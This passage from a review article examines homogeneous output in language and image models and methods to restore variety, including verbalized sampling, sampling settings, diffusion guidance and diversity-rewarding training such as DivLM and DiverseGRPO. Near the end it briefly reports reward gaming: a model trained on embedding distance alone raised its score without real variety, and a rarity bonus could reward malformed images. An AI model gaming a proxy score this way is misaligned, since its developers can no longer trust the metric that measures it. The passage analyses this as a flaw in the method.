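| Web fiction in OLMo 3's pretraining data | 4.0 | 1.2 |
| Stories in OLMo 3's post-training data | 52.7 | 108 |
| Stories by the four models | 2,428 | 1,221 |

"Elara" almost never appears in the novels but is fairly common in the post-training stories. Most of those stories derive from WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations, so models probably wrote many of them. If so, OLMo 3 may have learned the name from other models' output.

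But inheritance can't explain how common these words became, because only about 4% of the post-training stories contained any of the 11. The share was 3.0% in the SFT data, 8.0% in the DPO data and 10.9% in the reinforcement learning data, so the later stages may have favoured such stories. Hamilton and Mimno suggest that training steers models away from copyrighted characters and adult content, which were common in the other stories, but they haven't tested this.

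For images, Pfrommer and colleagues describe the clearest route to a narrower style, in which a fast generator learns to imitate a slower one's guided pictures, including their distortions. With both text and images, a model trained on another's output can inherit a narrow style after a single round of training, long before anything like model collapse occurs.

### Do people who write with AI write more alike?

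People can also pick up a model's ideas and phrasing, and their writing may later become training data. Several controlled experiments have found that AI help makes people's work more alike. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) describes one by Padmakumar and He, in which people wrote argumentative essays alone, with a base model, or with InstructGPT, a model trained on human feedback. Essays by different people were more alike in vocabulary and content when written with InstructGPT.

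AI can make people's work more alike just by supplying ideas. According to *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), Doshi and Hauser found that access to AI-generated ideas made individual stories better but more similar. Anderson and others found the same convergence when people used a language model to come up with ideas, even though each person felt more productive.

The most detailed evidence on where a person's contribution matters comes from *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026). The study divided story writing into six steps: a plan, a draft, and two rounds of review and revision. A different person or an AI agent carried out each step and passed the result on. In some chains, people or AI did every step. In the others, people did only one kind of step (planning, drafting, reviewing or revising), and AI did the rest.

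The study had 333 participants and produced 427 stories, counting each draft and revision separately. The stories came from only 153 chains, with 23 to 29 per arrangement. Independent raters judged creativity, and the researchers measured variety by comparing the meanings of stories written from the same prompt.

Stories written entirely by AI got higher creativity ratings than those written entirely by people, but they were less varied. Adding a human planner increased variety without lowering the creativity ratings, and the gain remained after all the later AI steps. Human revisers also increased variety, but their stories got lower ratings. Human drafters and reviewers made much less difference.

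The editing patterns help explain this. People often removed or transformed parts of a story, while AI agents tended to keep and elaborate on what was there. A story's original plan, whether unusual or conventional, could therefore survive to the end.

Li and colleagues tested teams in which AI did most of the work, so their results don't show how much ordinary users' writing converges. But the results fit Doshi and Hauser's finding. If a chatbot supplies the plot, writing the sentences yourself may do little to make the story different from everyone else's.

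## What makes outputs more varied, and at what cost?

A user who doesn't want the same plot as everyone else can start by changing the prompt, which takes almost no extra effort or computing power. Developers can also change how a model generates its output, or retrain it, but both take more computing power and can make the output worse.

### Asking for something specific

Language models can produce many more words and rhymes than they normally use. In *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, Matthews and Hamilton (2026) had 16 open models write roughly 1.1 million poems in 15 forms and on 248 subjects. Every model rhymed at least 3,794 different words, but the most common 1% of its rhyming pairs made up 31–50% of the rhymes in its poems. The share was 12% in a collection of published poems, but that collection had only 1,442 poems, and collection size affects this measure.

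The researchers advise users to ask for unusual things and to specify more of what they want. Their results suggest that naming a subject isn't enough, because every prompt named one and all the models still used the word "light" in more than 40% of their poems. Asked for a haiku about incarceration, OLMo 3.1 32B began with "Cold stone walls confine" and Llama 3.2 3B with "Cold steel walls confine".

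A prompt for a poem about prison still leaves the imagery and wording to the model. To get a very different poem, the user has to make some of those choices, which means doing more of the creative work. Consistent with this, Li's team found that AI-written stories became more varied when a person planned them.

### Asking for several answers with probabilities

Zhang and colleagues, who proposed the theory of typicality bias, also developed a technique called verbalized sampling. The user asks for several answers at once, with a probability for each. In their example, a chatbot that kept telling the same joke about coffee got this prompt instead:

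"Generate 5 responses with their corresponding probabilities. Tell me a joke about coffee."

It returned five different jokes, including one about a latte in therapy (probability 0.15) and one that called sad coffee "Depresso" (0.10).

A model with mode collapse still gives its most likely response, but a prompt that asks for a list changes what that response is. If the user asks for one joke, the response is the model's most likely joke. If the user asks for five, the response is a list of different jokes, since people rarely write lists that repeat one joke five times.

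Zhang and colleagues also think the stated probabilities recover much of what the base model learned. When asked directly for a US state, models kept naming a few, such as California and Texas. When Claude 4 Sonnet listed states with probabilities, those probabilities, averaged over ten tries, closely matched how often each state appears in a large collection of web text.

Other researchers have also found that models can describe a distribution but fail to draw from it accurately. In one example from *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), a model chose the digit 3 in 94.5% of 200 runs. *Sample What You Say* (2026) reports that models that favor one answer in this way can still describe the intended distribution correctly. A program can therefore get the distribution from the model and make the random draw itself.

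The next table shows how much answers differed in meaning with three kinds of prompt, averaged over the models Zhang and colleagues tested. Identical answers would score 0%.

| Task | One answer | Five answers | Five answers with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4% | 18.3% | 21.9% |
| Stories | 22.2% | 29.6% | 34.7% |
| Jokes | 30.0% | 58.8% | 62.5% |

Verbalized sampling, which asks a model for a list of answers with their probabilities, roughly doubled the variety of poems and jokes and raised that of stories by more than half. But most of the gain came from asking for a list, and the probabilities added little for jokes. Human raters saw the same pattern in the jokes. On a scale from 1 to 4, they rated variety at 1.83 for single answers, 2.93 for lists and 3.01 for lists with probabilities. For stories, they rated single answers (2.74) and plain lists (2.76) almost the same,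 but adding probabilities raised the rating to 3.06.

One set of stories had to begin with "Without a goodbye". With the ordinary prompt, all three examples opened with a woman called Elara vanishing from the home she shared with Liam. With verbalized sampling, one was about an email from a friend moving to Patagonia and another about the last star going out.

The technique also shows how much variety survives post-training. Poems from the base model behind Tülu 3 70B scored 45.4% on the same measure. After DPO, the model's poems scored 10.8% with an ordinary prompt but about 30% with verbalized sampling. Users can increase variety further by asking for answers with probabilities below a threshold, such as 0.01. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, variety rose as the threshold fell.

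Verbalized sampling makes the model write more, and a person or a program has to choose from its list of answers. Quality falls if the list is too long. Even with five answers, an AI judge gave lower scores to the smaller models' writing. Larger models lost less quality and gained 1.5 to 2 times as much variety as the smaller ones. On questions with many correct answers, such as naming a state, the share of correct answers fell from 100% to 96%.

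### Is prompting enough?

Jiang and colleagues, who described the Artificial Hivemind, concluded that developers need to change how they train models, so that variety doesn't depend on users. They based this on a test of min-p, a sampling method some researchers had recommended for making text more varied. The models' answers were nearly as alike with min-p as without it.

Min-p removes every token whose probability is below a set fraction of the top token's. If the fraction is 0.1 and the top token has a probability of 0.5, tokens below 0.05 are removed. If the top token has a probability of 0.99, the cut-off is 0.099 and only the top token remains. Since min-p only removes tokens, any extra variety has to come from the higher temperature it is supposed to make safe.

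In their third criticism of the Hivemind study, Schaeffer and colleagues reject the call for retraining. They argue that the failure of one sampling method is weak evidence about other methods, and that Jiang and colleagues didn't test any change in training. They also doubt that min-p increases variety at all. A reanalysis of human ratings collected by min-p's developers found that min-p had no advantage in quality, variety or the balance between them. Schaeffer also co-wrote that reanalysis, so it isn't independent support.

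To show that prompting can help, one study tested five rewordings of "Write a metaphor about time" on 15 models, and did the same for eleven other topics. One rewording asked for a "creative" metaphor. Another told the model to think of the metaphor most language models would produce and choose something else. The most effective one told the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery.

The main measure of variety was how many dimensions the answers' embeddings spread across. The poet prompt raised this number from about 17 to 29 for a typical model and from 44 to 120 for all the models' answers combined. Each of the five rewordings beat the original prompt in about 80–92% of comparisons.

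Embeddings can spread out when only the wording varies, so the team had a language model sort the answers by core idea. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance. With the strongest rewordings, the most common idea's share of the answers that the model could classify fell from 48% to about 35%. But the share of answers it couldn't classify rose from 20% to 39–45%, which makes both results hard to interpret. The team didn't test whether the new metaphors were good.

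Schaeffer and colleagues are right that the min-p test doesn't show a need for retraining. But their own experiment is better evidence of varied wording than of varied ideas, and the human ratings of verbalized sampling are stronger evidence for prompting. Schaeffer and colleagues answer the objection that users shouldn't have to do this work by saying that companies can add such instructions themselves, much as ChatGPT already rewrites image requests.

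### Changing the generation settings

Raising the temperature also takes little extra compute, but it makes both unusual and unsuitable words more likely. Zhang and colleagues tried temperatures from 0.4 to 1.4 when generating poems with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Verbalized sampling gave a better balance of variety and quality than ordinary prompts, and adjusting the temperature as well improved that balance further.

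For images, the equivalent step is to change guidance, which makes pictures follow the prompt but also makes them more alike. *Variational Optimal Control for Diffusion Guidance* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) proposes a version meant to follow the prompt without losing variety. Ordinary guidance directly exaggerates the prompt's effect on the network's estimate of the noise. The new method works out which change to the finished picture would make it fit the prompt better, then uses the network's derivatives to find the change to the current noisy picture that would produce it. It makes no correction in directions that wouldn't affect the finished picture.

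In a toy test on points along the branches of a tree, ordinary guidance removed stray points but also lost the outer parts of the branches, which the new method kept. On a model that generates images from object category labels, the new method lowered FID, a measure of distance from real photographs, from 2.27 to 2.04 with 250 denoising steps and from 7.58 to 4.44 with 25.

FID improves when pictures become more realistic or more varied, so these figures don't show how much variety increased. The test also didn't use written prompts. The derivatives take extra computing time, which Wang and colleagues reduce by recalculating them only at some steps.

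Other methods change the starting noise. Harrington, Koepke and colleagues (2026), in *It's Never Too Late*, show that two fast generators, SDXL-Turbo and Flux.1 [schnell], return very similar pictures when given the same prompt repeatedly. Adjusting the starting noise to make the pictures differ restored variety while keeping their quality. *Initialization is Half the Battle* (2026) warns that some ways of optimising the noise can reduce variety. Its method instead draws the noise at random from regions where guidance pulls less strongly towards one dominant kind of picture.

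A third approach changes the picture during denoising. *Don't Settle at the Mode!* (2026) reports that this gave more varied pictures from Qwen-Image and Sana-1.5, with only a marginal change in how well they matched their prompts. *Manifold-Constrained Noise Optimization for Diverse Diffusion Sampling* (2026) points out that fast generators leave little room for such corrections because they use so few steps. Making many pictures and keeping the most varied ones works with any generator, but it uses up the time that a fast one saves.

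### Rewarding variety in text

Other studies offer evidence that new training would help, though Jiang and colleagues offered none. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) describes Darling, a form of reinforcement learning that rewards answers for quality and for differing in meaning from other answers to the same prompt. On five tests of instruction following and creative writing, models trained with Darling gave better and more novel answers than models trained for quality alone.

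*CreativeInstruct* (2026) instead fine-tunes a model on examples that combine passages from a base model with passages from a post-trained one. The resulting model's outputs were more varied, with little loss of quality, and human judges preferred its creativity.

Solati Dehkordi and Lampos (2026) give the most detailed account of the drawbacks of making outputs more varied, in *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation*. They trained the base version of Llama 3.1 8B further on novels and stories. So that it could follow instructions, they then added 60% of the difference between the chat version's weights and the base version's. Adding more made the model more reliable but its stories less varied. At 60%, its stories were more varied than the chat version's, but only 11% were complete, compared with 73% of the chat version's.

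Reinforcement learning then repaired the quality and increased the variety further. The model wrote ten stories for each prompt and earned points for spreading them over different genres, styles and tones. It also earned points for using names that the other stories didn't. For a story with one name, the score was

(1 − number of other stories with that name / 9)^5

A unique name scores 1, and a name shared with one other story scores 0.55. If four of the ten stories are about Elara, each of the four scores 0.13. A story earns points for variety only if it passes at least two of three basic checks: following the prompt, being complete, and containing no commentary by the model.

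The table compares the result, called DivLM, with the chat version and with two rival methods that the researchers ran themselves. "Distance" measures how much the stories' embeddings differed. People rated quality and variety from 1 to 5.

| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | Automatic quality score (0–1) | Distance | Human rating of quality | Human rating of variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat version | 0.92 | 0.125 | not tested | not tested |
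| DQO | 0.98 | 0.135 | 4.01 | 2.82 |
| DDPO | 0.53 | 0.236 | 1.79 | 2.95 |
| DivLM | 0.99 | 0.226 | 4.02 | 3.87 |

Stories people wrote for the same prompts had an average distance of 0.297, so DivLM closed more than half of the gap between the chat version and people. It closed about a third of the gap for Gemma 2 9B, whose training settings the researchers hadn't tuned.

DDPO's stories were the furthest apart by embedding distance, but fewer than 2% of them were complete, and the raters didn't find them especially varied. This shows that embeddings can make poor writing look varied. It doesn't prove that DDPO is generally bad, because researchers may not tune a rival method as carefully as its developers would.

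In another test, the researchers rewarded embedding distance alone. The distance rose to 0.230, but the range of tones and styles stayed close to the chat version's. Training for variety therefore has the same weakness as training for beauty, in that the model learns to raise the score whether or not readers notice a difference.

### Rewarding variety in images

Liu and colleagues, who explained how one kind of picture takes over during training, counter this by giving rarer kinds a bonus. Their method, DiverseGRPO, sorts the pictures made from one prompt into groups that look alike, then scores each picture as

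quality + 0.7 × √(all pictures / pictures in its group)

Suppose again that studio portraits have a quality score of 8.1 and snapshots 8.0. If eight of ten pictures are studio portraits, each portrait gets a bonus of 0.78, for a total of 8.88. Each of the two snapshots gets a bonus of 1.57, for a total of 9.57, so training makes snapshots more common. Their advantage shrinks as they become more common, and the mixture settles at about 55% studio portraits and 45% snapshots. Without the bonus, snapshots would almost disappear.

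The bonus can also reward a rare mistake. If one picture in ten has a malformed body and the other nine look alike, the malformed one gets a bonus of 2.21 and the others get 0.74. It could score almost 1.5 points lower on quality and still have a higher total score. DivLM guards against this by giving the variety reward only to stories that pass its basic checks.

DiverseGRPO also keeps the generator close to its original version during the early denoising steps, which determine the layout. In tests with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and Flux, it produced 14–19% more visual variety than ordinary GRPO, with slightly higher quality scores. But most of those scores came from reward models, which often rate conventional pictures higher. Ordinary GRPO was also run without its usual penalty, which probably made the gain in variety look larger. Variety still fell during training with DiverseGRPO,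 but more slowly than with ordinary GRPO.

### Krea's approach

Fine-tuning on one person's work, such as Dorothea Lange's photographs or an author's complete works, is a more direct way to escape the default style. Each new style requires a separate round of training, and the resulting model is limited to that style. But if many people train models on different artists, the outputs will differ from one model to another.

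For Krea 2, Lee and colleagues tried to keep many styles in one generator. They removed all AI-made images from the pretraining data because even a small share biased the output. They attribute this to such images being easier to learn. They used aesthetic scores only to drop the worst pictures, never to make attractive ones appear more often in training. They also removed over-represented subjects, checked their captions against about 5 million concepts from Wikipedia, and gave priority to pictures of rare concepts.

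Preference training began with a large set of automatically generated comparisons. A second stage used only human judgements, all from people at Krea who knew the model's quirks. These judgements also helped train the aesthetic reward model for reinforcement learning. This approach avoids merging the tastes of thousands of strangers, but it gives a few people's tastes a lot of influence.

Krea 2 uses a language model, called a prompt expander, to add detail to short requests. Training rewards the expander when the images generated from one prompt differ from each other. When the team reduced this reward as training went on, variety collapsed, so they now keep it active throughout. Users can also supply images as style examples and control how strongly each one affects the result.

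This approach takes far more work than writing a new prompt. The team had to build its own filters, collect its own ratings and train a second model to write the prompts. Apart from the collapse in the prompt expander, the report gives no measurements of variety with and without each step, so outsiders can't tell which steps are worth copying.

### Does an "opinionated" model remove the AI look?

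People sometimes call a generator "opinionated" if it was trained to follow one deliberate taste, as FLUX.1 Krea, the company's earlier model, was. Such training can remove particular features, such as waxy skin and blurred backgrounds, so a viewer who has learned to look for those may mistake the results for photographs.

But FLUX.1 Krea still has a default style, and people can learn to recognise that too. The main advantage of an unfamiliar style is that few people use it yet. If millions of people used FLUX.1 Krea, its usual lighting and framing would probably become the next AI look.

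Krea's next model seems to reflect this problem. Lee and colleagues say that creative users need to search across styles instead of receiving "a single polished default", and they designed the prompt expander to avoid imposing a house style. This addresses sameness better than a new default would, provided that people use the controls. Someone who types three words and accepts the first picture will still get whatever style the expander and generator produce by default.

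### When narrow output is useful

Variety has little value or does harm for many requests. Some questions have only one right answer, and a company illustrating a manual wants every picture to match. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that generators with a narrow set of default styles are "effective production tools". Someone who needs one acceptable picture quickly may reasonably prefer a reliable default to a surprising result.

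Variety matters more when people want several options to compare or will use the output as training data. Zhang and colleagues had two models write 1,000 mathematics questions with each kind of prompt, then fine-tuned smaller models on them. The smaller models' average accuracy was 32.8% before fine-tuning, 30.6% after fine-tuning on questions from ordinary prompts, and 36.1% after fine-tuning on questions from verbalized sampling.

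Some uses need outputs in particular proportions rather than as much variety as possible. *Sample What You Say* argues that restoring diversity is no substitute for matching a stated distribution. If 90% of voters support a proposal, a simulated poll that splits evenly is wrong, even though its answers are more varied.
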